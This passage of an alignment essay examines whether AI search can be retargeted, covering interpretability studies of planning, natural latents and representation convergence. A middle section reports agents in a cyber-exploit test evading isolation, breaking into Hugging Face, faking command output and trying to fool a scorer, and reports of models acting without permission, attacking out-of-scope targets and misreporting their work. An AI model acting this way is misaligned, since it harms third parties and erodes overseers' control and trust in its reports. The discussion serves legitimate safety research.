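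Hanna and Ameisen credit *On the biology of a large language model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) with the first causal evidence for both. Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". They looked at the model's features, which are patterns of activation that each stand for one concept, and found that the feature for "rabbit" was active before the model reached that word. When they changed the planned word inside the model, it ended the line with a different word and changed the words before it to fit.

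This is the closest these studies come to retargeting. The researchers found a representation of an aim and replaced it, and the model worked towards the new one without further training. However, the aim was a single word to end a line, which is a subgoal of completing the couplet. To make the model do something other than complete the couplet, an engineer would have to edit whatever set that task, and the experiment does not show that there is a single place to make that edit.

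Hanna and Ameisen then looked for the same abilities in five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In the simplest test, the model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose "an" over "a" before it can write "accountant", so the right article depends on a word it hasn't written yet. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-weight models did better, but only the largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it.

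The researchers used transcoders, additional models that split a network's activations into features, and found features for the planned word, such as "accountant". Switching these features off made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases where the model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-weight models. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to choose anyway.

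The results were weaker for rhyming couplets, which require planning over a longer distance. The largest model produced a correct rhyme for about 60% of 985 first lines. Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

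To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether the wording of the altered second line made the new rhyme easier to reach. They removed the last word from both the altered line and the original, then had the model finish each one while they kept boosting the new rhyme. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered wording did not seem to help. Qwen-3 mostly appeared to write the line without preparing for the rhyme until near the end. In a few cases, the larger models had features used to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night", around one rhyming word.

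Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan piecemeal, with different circuits for different tasks, starting with common ones. This is evidence against models of this size having the single general planner that retargeting would need. They also suggest that training on text may produce so little planning because the model is always given the correct preceding words. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still sees "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output have to continue from their own bad choices, so they may face more pressure to plan.

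### Where the rhyme information sits

A second study of couplets, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), used larger models. It tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. Ma and Rui focused on the line break, the last position before the model starts the second line. If a model chooses its rhyme in advance, that is a natural place to store it.

Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and did so more accurately in larger models. The researchers then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on that information. In one example, they took a first line ending in "fright" and inserted activations from the same line ending in "fear". A successful patch made the model finish with "and hoped that someone would appear".

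When Ma and Rui patched every layer at the line break at once, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme 67% of the time, while no other model exceeded 7%. The others relied on the last word of the first line throughout. Patching that word switched the rhyme 76% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 75% in Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 1% and 2% at the line break. A probe could read rhyme information at the line break in these models, but they seem to have taken it from the original word when it was needed.

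In Gemma-3-27B, the position that mattered most for the rhyme moved from the rhyme word to the line break at around the 30th layer. Ma and Rui traced the change to five attention heads. Patching only these heads reproduced about 90% of the largest effect from patching one whole layer. They used only five pairs of first lines, so the exact numbers are uncertain. They also did not test whether the rest of the line adapted to the new rhyme, so the result is evidence that the model stores and uses a rhyme in advance, but not that it works backward from the rhyme to write the line.

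The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In one, Qwen models did not store a rhyme at the line break that affected their output, and in the other, they showed little preparation for the rhyme. Gemma-3-27B is an exception, and size alone does not explain it, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not behave the same way. The probes would have been misleading about most of the models. For example, an engineer who found a readable "plan" at the line break in Qwen3-32B and rewrote it there would have changed almost nothing.

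### Plans that change as the model writes

Even a plan that a model is using may not last. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) propose that a model's first plan is shaped by its general expectations, because a human prompt differs slightly from the text the model itself would write, and that the plan shifts as the model's own text accumulates and makes it more certain about the task.

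In one experiment, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to make 60 guesses in a row at the heights of random British adults, and measured how well the models' activations at each point predicted later guesses. Predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But for a fixed distance ahead, they improved as the sequence went on, with the activations accounting for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's later guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

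A second experiment measured the false start directly. The models received 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve with a known average and continued the sequence. When the average was 0, Llama's first number averaged −9.6. When Llama continued from its own earlier output instead, its first number averaged −2.7. Qwen showed a smaller and less consistent change.

The researchers read activations and varied the prompt but did not edit activations, so their experiments cannot show that the predicted numbers were plans. They had the models always pick the most likely next token, and a long list produced that way may settle into a regular pattern, which would make later entries easy to predict without planning. But if the researchers' account is right, a plan that engineers read at the beginning of an answer may not be the one the model follows.

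The table lists the answers for each study. For the language models, "goal" means the word or rhyme the model was preparing to write.

| Study | Does the network search? | Is the goal separate from the search? | Did anyone change the goal and get competent pursuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues (Sokoban) | Suggested by how decoded plans develop | Not isolated | No, they changed a step of the plan |
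| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) (Sokoban) | No explicit search found, low confidence | Not isolated; editing the next target had little effect | No, and the network usually abandoned worse plans |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) (Sokoban) | Mostly yes: it builds and compares partial routes | Partly: the board supplies the target squares, but the aim is in the weights | No, they changed moves, routes and planning range |
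| Jenner and colleagues (chess) | Looks ahead along one line; comparison untested | Not tested | No |
| Cruz (chess) | Some evidence of comparing two lines | Not tested | No, both lines aimed at winning |
| Lindsey and colleagues (couplets) | Plans forward and backward; comparison not shown | Yes, for the planned word | Yes, for one word |
| Hanna and Ameisen (sentences and couplets) | Short-range planning, with separate circuits for each task | Yes, for planned words and rhymes | Partly: new rhymes about 40% of the time, with little preparation |
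| Ma and Rui (couplets) | Not tested | Yes, for the rhyme, but only Gemma-3-27B used it at the line break | Partly: the rhyme changed, but they did not test the rest of the line |
| Yan and colleagues (number sequences) | Not tested | Not tested | No |

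## Search carried out in text, and changing its goal by prompt

Most of the networks in the previous section had to plan within one pass or a few rounds of computation. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, can use many more passes. Their writing, called a chain of thought, often contains several attempts, checks on each attempt and decisions to start again. Because the model can read everything written so far on each new pass, the search can continue for as long as the token budget lasts.

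Much of this search looks like the babble and prune that Wentworth thought hopeless for large problems, except that a trained network generates the attempts and many of them are good. The goal also seems easy to find, because it is written in the prompt. If a new prompt were enough to change what the system aims at, nobody would need to look inside it to retarget it.

### Instructing, swapping the evaluator and rewiring

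Suppose a reasoning model is planning the grocery trip from the earlier example, and the user wants the cheapest trip. The model writes 100 plans. A separate program, the evaluator, adds up each plan's cost and returns the cheapest plan. Then the user decides that time matters more than money.

If the user asks for the quickest trip instead, the model writes different plans. This works as long as the model treats the request as its goal, but the request doesn't guarantee that it will.

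Engineers can instead swap the evaluator for a program that adds up minutes. This doesn't require telling the model about the change or relying on it to follow a new instruction, but the model will go on writing cheap plans, and the evaluator can choose only among those. If one cheap plan in ten is also quick enough, 100 attempts will almost certainly include one. If only one in a thousand is, the chance drops to about 10%.

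Rewiring means finding and editing the internal state that makes the model aim for cheap trips, without changing the request or the evaluator. Only rewiring retargets the search in Wentworth's sense. It would matter most if the model had its own goal, such as sending customers to a particular supermarket, that shaped its plans regardless of what the user asked for.

Many reasoning models judge their own attempts as they write, and rewording the prompt to change their standard is just another way of instructing them. Engineers also use evaluators' scores to adjust a model's weights during training. Swapping the evaluator in that case is ordinary retraining, which brings back the inner alignment problem.

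### The argument over OpenAI's o-series

Commenters argued about this under Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*, a gloomy December 2024 post about the direction of alignment research. One had repeated Shah's objection that search uses too much computation. Another found this ironic because machine learning researchers were now the ones enthusiastic about inefficient search, since OpenAI's o-series, an early line of reasoning models, was getting better results by computing longer on each problem.

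This critic of Shah's argument reasoned that if the o-series worked by producing attempts and discarding the bad ones, something had to select which to discard. That might be the system's own judgement, based on a target in the prompt, or an outside tool such as a proof checker. Engineers could easily replace either one, so a great deal of capability might depend on a search that people could retarget by changing one compact element. The critic conceded that many of the algorithms networks learn would probably be much messier.

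Shah stood by his view. He had expected for years that the first powerful AIs would be expensive to run, so he was not surprised that thinking for longer gave better results. He saw "a world of difference" between a system that benefits from thinking longer and one with an explicitly represented goal that engineers could retarget. He seriously doubted that the first transformative AIs (those powerful enough to reshape society) would have such a goal, but he was uncertain about later superintelligence.

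Shah agreed that people would be able to redirect near-future systems by changing the prompt or the evaluator, and pointed out that this was already true of any chatbot. If it stayed true up to superintelligence, he would say that alignment had turned out not to be a problem. No AI would have schemed against its developers or caused trouble by exploiting systematic mistakes in their supervision. He thought this outcome plausible, but when he judges a plan like retargeting, he assumes there is a problem to solve.

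The critic did not dispute this. On Shah's account, the compact element still exists but is much less useful as a safety plan, because a new prompt helps only if the system is already disposed to follow it. An external evaluator avoids this problem but is useful in fewer cases. Another commenter expected this kind of search to work well only on problems where answers are easy to check and training data is easy to get. Proof checkers provide such a check in mathematics, but nobody has an equivalent for "what the user intends".

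### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Shah's answer suggests a test of the two views. If instructions were enough, capable systems would stay within them and not exploit gaps in supervision, but events in 2026 went against this prediction.

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents (language models that can run commands and use tools) on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit software flaws. Each agent was instructed to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, using only one specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what followed from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought.

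About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a shared software store. Around 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their chains of thought show that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. At least one agent judged it malicious and stayed out.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible to complete in the permitted way. According to OpenAI's August technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents seem to have followed the instructions most reliably when they could do so and still succeed.

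The agents' beliefs about the evaluator are especially relevant to retargeting. Within hours, they had found a way to compute the flags without using the specified flaw. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check, so a computed flag would have passed. The agents spent days trying to fool this nonexistent scorer, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

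If engineers had replaced the real scorer during those days, the agents would probably have carried on as before, because they were responding to the scorer they imagined. Changing an evaluator affects a system's plans only if the system learns about the change or is trained further with the new evaluator. Otherwise the evaluator can only accept or reject what the system produces. In this case, the agents had already broken into another company's computers by that point.

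The evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra is thinner because it comes from press accounts of OpenAI's internal tests, and these accounts give no rates. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "there's a trade-off" for safety and alignment. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the other side of that trade-off was that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Training a system to keep going despite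 obstacles may also teach it to treat a user's limits as obstacles.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier release, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in a smaller set of runs for GPT-5.5. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets after being told that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, for example because it judged the action harmless. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and warned that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

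All of these systems accept instructions, but all of them sometimes did things that nobody had asked for or that someone had forbidden. Shah's condition for there being no problem therefore no longer holds, at least for exploiting supervision. The evidence of scheming against people is weaker. The Hugging Face agents tried to deceive an automated scorer, but Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI both found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

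Shah's critic has some support too. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that using the system prompt and surrounding software from its public products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold without changing the weights. The company calls some of these experiments preliminary, and because it changed the prompt and the software together, its figure does not show how much of the drop came from the prompt alone. Even a rare lapse can matter a great deal when agents share what they find. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them, and hundreds of agents later joined the attack that followed.

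### What the agents may have been aiming at

None of this shows that the agents had an internal goal that engineers could rewire. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is a judgement about behaviour that has several possible explanations.

The agents may have wanted a passing score. Their attention to the scorer fits this, and 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour gave reasons involving the scorer. An AI system sorted these reasons, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check its work carefully. One agent set up a device to report on the real scorer to help the others, then removed it because the device might have spoiled the agent's own result. But other agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something. Many of these already believed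 that they would fail, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

The agents on the message board may also have been following instructions from the wrong source. They received assignments from other agents, and one agent acted as an organiser, sending roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. If a search takes its goal from text, anyone who can add to that text can change the goal, so another agent can redirect the system with a sentence just as a user can.

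Or the agents may have had no overall goal and acted on habits from training. OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time directly and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident. Such habits would resemble the many small rules described earlier, so there would be no single goal to replace.

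An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could give agents an unsolvable task and tell them truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted a passing score should submit the computed flag and stop, while agents that wanted to help the others should keep working for the group. Wijk and colleagues could not run this kind of experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their agreement with OpenAI also ruled out studying how the behaviour arose in training. Even a clear result would show only what the agents pursue. To find out whether a goal is stored in one editable place, researchers would have to intervene inside the network, as others did with the Sokoban player.

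### Whether to retarget the model or its text

A reasoning model's text contains much of what Wentworth expected to find inside the network, including the stated task, the subgoals, and the plans it tried and dropped. Engineers can read this text without special tools, and it was informative in the Hugging Face case. In at least 96 of the transcripts, the agents had faked the recorded output of commands, mostly as small tests, but they showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought. Models that hide their goals are a harder case, which a later section covers.

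Still, the text cannot be the whole target. AISI's results varied widely between models, which suggests that much of the difference lies in the weights. Something in the network determines which parts of the text count as the goal, how a limit is balanced against a task, and when to stop trying. In Wentworth's terms, the prompt supplies a candidate for the outermost call, and the network determines whether it is used. More of the search may also move out of the text over time. Shah's critic thought it might be possible to train a model to reproduce the results of many branching attempts in a single chain of thought, much as the internalisation experiments compressed written steps into weights.

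The plan's main target is still the model that writes the text, but engineers would also have to deal with the text itself. If they replaced an agent's internal goal halfway through a long task, the agent would still be reading its old plans, which often came to millions of tokens in the ExploitGym runs. Those notes might lead it back to the old goal, much as the Sokoban network dropped its imposed plans once the editing stopped. Engineers could clear the notes and restart the agent, but other agents would still have any messages it had sent them. In the July incident, one agent passed its research to another with a larger budget, which then assigned parts of the work to many more. Changing the first agent's goal at that point would not have stopped the project.

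## Whether the network contains the concept to aim at

Even if training produces a search with a goal input and engineers find it, they still need something to write into that input. In the maze, it would be the network's pattern for "door". For a system that works in the wider world, it would be something like "what the user intends". Wentworth's plan assumes that the network already has such a concept or can express it.

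The assumption that the network contains the concept to aim at combines three claims. The first is that different learners arrive at much the same everyday concepts, such as doors and trees. The second is that they arrive at much the same concepts of human value. The third is that a given network stores the concept in a form that engineers can find and the search can use. Most of the evidence is about everyday concepts, and it does not carry over to the other two claims. A network could have an excellent concept of doors and a poor one of fairness. It could also predict people's judgements of fairness very well without storing a concept of fairness in any one place.

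### Why some concepts might be natural

Wentworth's usual example, described in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, is a gas in a sealed box. The molecules keep colliding, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their speed and direction. If every collision made an error ten times larger, an error of one part in a trillion would be as large as the speed itself after 12 collisions. No real observer knows every molecule perfectly, so the details of the starting arrangement soon become useless for prediction, and only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box still help.

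Wentworth argues that this would hold equally for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, because the argument depends on the gas and hardly at all on the observer. He calls this the "territory-first" approach to abstraction. If most of the world works like the gas, with a few summary quantities carrying all the information that lasts, then any capable learner has a reason to track those quantities.

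A learner may not track a quantity even when it has a reason to. One critic of Wentworth pointed out that nobody had a formal concept of pressure or temperature in 1600, so people managed without one for about 99.8% of our species' 200,000 years. Another doubted that even a gas determines how it should be summarized. A physicist has to group the gas's possible states to define its entropy, and the physics does not settle how to group them. The point about 1600 is less of a problem for a network that learns temperature from the writing of people who already have the concept, but more of a problem for concepts that people have not worked out clearly, which may include human values.

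### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell have turned the idea into mathematics. In Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025), a latent is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Take two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common.
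- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero, or close to zero in the approximate version.

H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X₁, measured in bits. An unseen toss of a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty.

For the gas, X₁ and X₂ could be two well-separated chunks. Measuring either one gives almost the same temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about the other. Temperature therefore approximately meets both conditions.

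Coin tosses make the conditions easier to check. Suppose a mint makes two types of coin in equal numbers. One lands heads 30% of the time and the other 70%. Someone picks a coin and tosses it 100 times, then another 100 times, and the two runs are X₁ and X₂. There are several candidates for Λ:

| Candidate for Λ | Are the runs independent once Λ is known? | Is either run enough to work out Λ? |
|---|---|---|
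| The type of coin | Yes | Yes, almost perfectly |
| The type of coin and its exact weight | Yes | No, if the tosses carry no trace of the weight |
| The full record of the first run | Yes | No, the second run can't supply it |
| A fact true of every coin, such as "it is a coin" | No | Yes, trivially |

Only the type of coin passes both tests. After one run of 100 tosses, less than 0.0001 bits of uncertainty about the type remain. If each run had only ten tosses, about 0.32 bits would remain, so the type would be a much rougher natural latent.

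It gets harder when the bias can take any value. Wentworth and Lorell consider two runs of 1,000 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%. Given the exact bias, the runs are independent, but one run only determines the bias to within about three percentage points. Which side comes up more often is much easier to recover, with just 0.058 bits of uncertainty left after seeing the other run. But knowing this doesn't make the runs independent. Coins that land heads 51% and 99% of the time both usually give more heads than tails, so the first run still contains a lot of information about the second. A concept can therefore be precise enough to explain everything two parts share, or coarse enough to recover from either part, without being both.

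### What the theorem guarantees

In the main theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, model the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They make the same predictions about them, and each has a latent conditional on which X₁ and X₂ are independent. The theorem is that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. In alignment terms, Alice could be a person and Bob an AI.

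Bob's latent accounts for everything the two runs have in common, so it must contain any information that appears in both. Alice can recover her natural latent from either run alone, so Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could choose the full record of either run as his latent. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever he chooses, it must be a function of each run separately, which is the redundancy condition.

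If Alice's latent also included the coin's weight, she would have no such guarantee, because Bob could predict the tosses just as well without representing weight. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information.

The theorem also tolerates errors. For the coin with an unknown bias, it guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often. Wentworth and Lorell note that a more careful calculation lowers this bound to about 0.058 bits.

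This is a real result about translation between different minds, but retargeting needs more than it provides.

Natural latents do not always exist. Two parts of the world may share information even though no single summary both explains that information and appears in full in each part. The theorem does not show that "what the user intends" or "human values" is a natural latent.

The agents also have to agree on predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. They may disagree about everything else, which helps because a capable AI will often predict better than people do, but the guarantee covers only the parts where they agree.

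It also does not follow that learners will converge on natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect that they often will, because a system that can pass along only a little information should keep the smallest sufficient summary. They offer this as an intuition, without proof.

The biggest gap for retargeting is that Bob may not have stored "a function of Bob's latent" at all. If Bob keeps the full record of the first run, someone could work out the type of coin by counting the heads, but an engineer who looked in Bob's mind for "the type of coin" would find only 100 separate results. Likewise, the AI may know enough to determine what its user intends without having any pattern that represents it.

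### Standing objections

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner split the natural abstraction hypothesis into two parts that people often conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that the kind of mathematics behind natural latents describes those abstractions well. Either could be true without the other. The retargeting plan depends on universality, while the theorem mainly concerns the redundant information hypothesis.

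They also break universality into smaller claims. One is that systems pick from the same fairly small stock of information. For example, one observer of a spinning gear may track its speed and another its temperature, but neither tracks the motion of each atom. Another is that the stock consists of roughly separate items. Otherwise a system could track any of endless blends, such as twice the speed plus a third of the temperature, and an engineer looking for "speed" would find something related but not quite the right target. Charlie Steiner, another critic, has suggested that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for them to be useful in alignment.

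The three critics made several complaints about the theory as it stood in 2023, and Wentworth accepted a number of them. One complaint was that the theorems applied only to infinitely large systems. The 2025 theorem largely resolves this by giving error bounds for finite cases such as the coins.

They also objected that the results depend on how one divides the world into variables. Wentworth replied that physical space provides a strongly preferred division, since nobody would naturally define a variable by mixing the states of five distant places. One critic answered that physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, a reasonable description that mixes distant things. The 2025 theorem does not resolve this, because it assumes that the agents already agree on a division.

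A third complaint was that the theory did not explain how a mind encodes its abstractions. Wentworth agreed completely and said he was working on it, but he still listed the question as open in 2025. He wrote that natural latents reveal much more about which information a system has to pass around than about how to represent it. He also described a "mind-first" approach, which would look for general laws governing how patterns in the world end up inside a trained network, and called it much more wide open than the work on physical systems. To find a concept in a network, an engineer needs to know how the network encodes its abstractions.

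A commenter under *The Plan − 2025 Update* thought the theory covered too much. They saw a particular tree and the category "tree" as very different kinds of abstraction, and thought researchers should study particular words in detail before looking for a general theory. Another commenter compared asking for the formula for good concepts with asking for the formula for a strong economy, to which many separate ideas contribute. These comments are mostly judgements about research strategy, but they count against expecting engineers to be able to use one theorem to find every kind of concept.

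### Whether trained networks converge

There is also direct evidence from networks. Much of the current debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable models are converging on a shared statistical model of the world behind their data. They expected this even when models learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text.

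One way to measure convergence is to compare how two networks arrange the same items. Suppose researchers have 1,000 photographs with captions. A vision model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space, and a language model does the same for each caption. The researchers find the ten nearest neighbours of each photograph and of its caption, and count how many items are on both lists. Two unrelated arrangements would share about 1% of neighbours. Other measures compare the whole arrangement, including how far apart distant items are.

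*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making a network deeper or wider can raise scores like these even if what it has learned is no more similar to what the other network has learned. Part of the reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores were independent noise, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5.

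Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by using shuffled data to estimate how similar the networks would look by chance. Afterwards, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, even when they were trained on different kinds of data, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove the growth in whole-arrangement similarity, because it works on the maximum over layers. They conclude that whether whole arrangements converge is still an open question. They agree that the evidence so far comes from neighbour overlap, a weak form of agreement in their framework, whereas the original hypothesis claims the strongest form.

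Agreement about which concepts are neighbours is more useful for translating between networks than for choosing a goal. Two models might both place "honest" near "frank" and "sincere" but differ in how far they place a tactful white lie from these concepts. A search that ranks plans by honesty would depend on those distances.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights, reports that the similarity between models was mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision. It was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612 out of 1), which suggests that part of the similarity comes from the networks' design. These scores use a whole-arrangement measure, one of the kinds that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable, so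 the gap may partly reflect the measure. Retargeting needs a concept that the planning machinery can use, and similar processing of the input is weak evidence that one exists.

Older results are mixed on whether different networks learn the same individual features. Chan, Lang and Jenner mention image networks that develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. They also cite a 2023 study in which networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations of a simple mathematical task.

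### What the networks may be converging on

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but finds no consensus about what the representations converge to. Huh and colleagues argue that they converge to reality itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) questions this and suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, as a claim about a shared statistical model of the observations. It draws on an old philosophical puzzle about a pattern that responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights. Correlations alone don't settle whether the pattern means "horse" and is sometimes mistaken, or means "horse or cow on a dark night" and makes no mistakes.

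Other critics think shared data explains most of the similarity. People photograph what interests them, with cameras that record the light human eyes can see, and they write about the same things using the same categories. Two networks trained on this material will have a lot in common whether or not an alien would use the same concepts. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds a middle possibility, in which some systems share some representations. It points out that the universal view assumes a single best way to represent the world, which makes every difference between systems look like noise.

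A commenter in this debate described an experiment that suggests another condition. A network that could fit its training text with 97% accuracy memorised particular associations and transferred nothing to new material. A network of the same design, trained on too much text to memorise, reached only 42.75% accuracy but learned concepts that also worked on novels it had never seen. This is an informal report of one project, but it fits the view that networks learn general concepts when they have no room to store everything separately.

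For retargeting, engineers want the network to share human concepts, whether it does so because of its human training data or because of the structure of reality. But agreement that depends on training with human writing and photographs could weaken as developers rely more on other kinds of training. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, for instance, rewards a system for results, and the concepts that help it get results need not be ones that people use.

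### Concepts that depend on the mind

A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* raised a further objection about concepts of value. Some abstractions may be natural only for a particular kind of mind. Love, humour and perhaps consciousness could be natural concepts for people but rather unnatural for an AI, in which case the network might never form them in anything like the human way.

One possible reply uses the definition of a natural latent. An observer can have the concept of a gas's temperature without being a gas. Similarly, suppose X₁ is how two people treat each other one week and X₂ is how they treat each other a month later. Their affection explains much of what the two weeks have in common, and an observer could often infer it from either week. An AI that has to predict people therefore has a reason to track affection, whether or not it can feel any. Training on fiction and letters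 gives language models plenty of practice at this.

But this reply addresses love only as something that happens in the world. The reader also argued that building such concepts into an AI would not be enough, because how people extend their values to new situations depends partly on how their minds work. People revise their values as they learn more and argue with each other. In situations nobody has faced, an AI with an accurate concept of what people value today might extend it differently than people would.

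The natural latent approach makes this worse, because what best explains people's behavior is not what they would endorse. A person's choices in two separate weeks share the effects of habit, tiredness and social pressure as well as values, and a latent that accounts for everything the two weeks have in common has to include all of these. Another commenter described human values as a mixture of drives, habits, principles and institutions, each of which gets its meaning from the rest of the mind. If that is right, there may be no compact concept of human values for the network to learn, only a concept of people as a whole.

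The first reader saw two possible solutions. One is to build an AI whose mind works like a human's, which the researcher Steven Byrnes is pursuing. The other is to describe the target indirectly, as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The reader doubted that an AI would form the concept of CEV without being taught it. Even if the AI had the concept, they found it hard to imagine how anyone would point a search at it.

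Another commenter replied that a human-like design makes an AI more likely to have concepts of human value but does nothing to help us point at them, which a good outcome requires. This problem affects the whole plan, and the gap between having a concept and being able to point at it can be wide. In the couplet experiments, a probe could read the rhyme in most of the models at a point where rewriting it changed almost nothing.

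### Comparing the candidate targets

Wentworth's original proposal, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, leaves the choice of target open, apart from his guess that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier to express than "human values". He gave no reasons for this order and did not say where corrigibility would come in it. The table gives possible reasons for the order in language models, based on what their training requires.

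| Target | Why the network might have the concept | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the user intends | Following a request often means guessing what the person wants | Engineers have to tie a general concept of intention to one person at one time |
| Human mimicry | Predicting what people write is the first thing the model learns | It needs a choice of person and situation, and includes people's mistakes |
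| Human values | Human writing is full of moral judgements and arguments | What people do, what they say and what they would endorse can all differ |
| Corrigibility | Stories and workplaces provide examples of accepting correction | There are few examples of a more capable agent sincerely deferring to a less capable one |

Wentworth's guess is plausible given the evidence available to a model. A model gets evidence about people's intentions whenever someone says it has misunderstood them, and every sentence it reads is a sample of human behaviour. Evidence about what humanity would endorse after long reflection is much rarer, because nobody has done that reflection.

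It is harder to say whether the network contains corrigibility, which is less about the world than about how the AI relates to its overseers. A corrigible system would let its overseers change its goal and would not manipulate them into leaving the goal alone. The network may contain all the parts of this concept but not the whole, in which case engineers would have to assemble it from concepts such as "overseer", "goal" and "manipulate". Each part and the combination would have to mean what the engineers intended. If each of five parts had an independent 90% chance of matching what they intended, all five would match only 59% of the time.

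Aiming at what the user intends also requires combining concepts, because "the user" has to refer to the right person. In the ExploitGym incident, agents took assignments from an organiser that was itself an agent. If a network's concept of a user covers anyone who sends it instructions, a system aimed at what its user intends could end up serving the organiser.

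## Pointing strong search at an imperfect concept

Suppose training has built a search with a goal input, and the network has a concept close to what the engineers want. Using that concept as the search's goal could still go badly, because the network learned it to recognise and predict things, whereas the search would use it to choose among an enormous number of plans. Flaws in the concept that hardly matter for recognition can determine which plan the search chooses.

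### From recognising to evaluating

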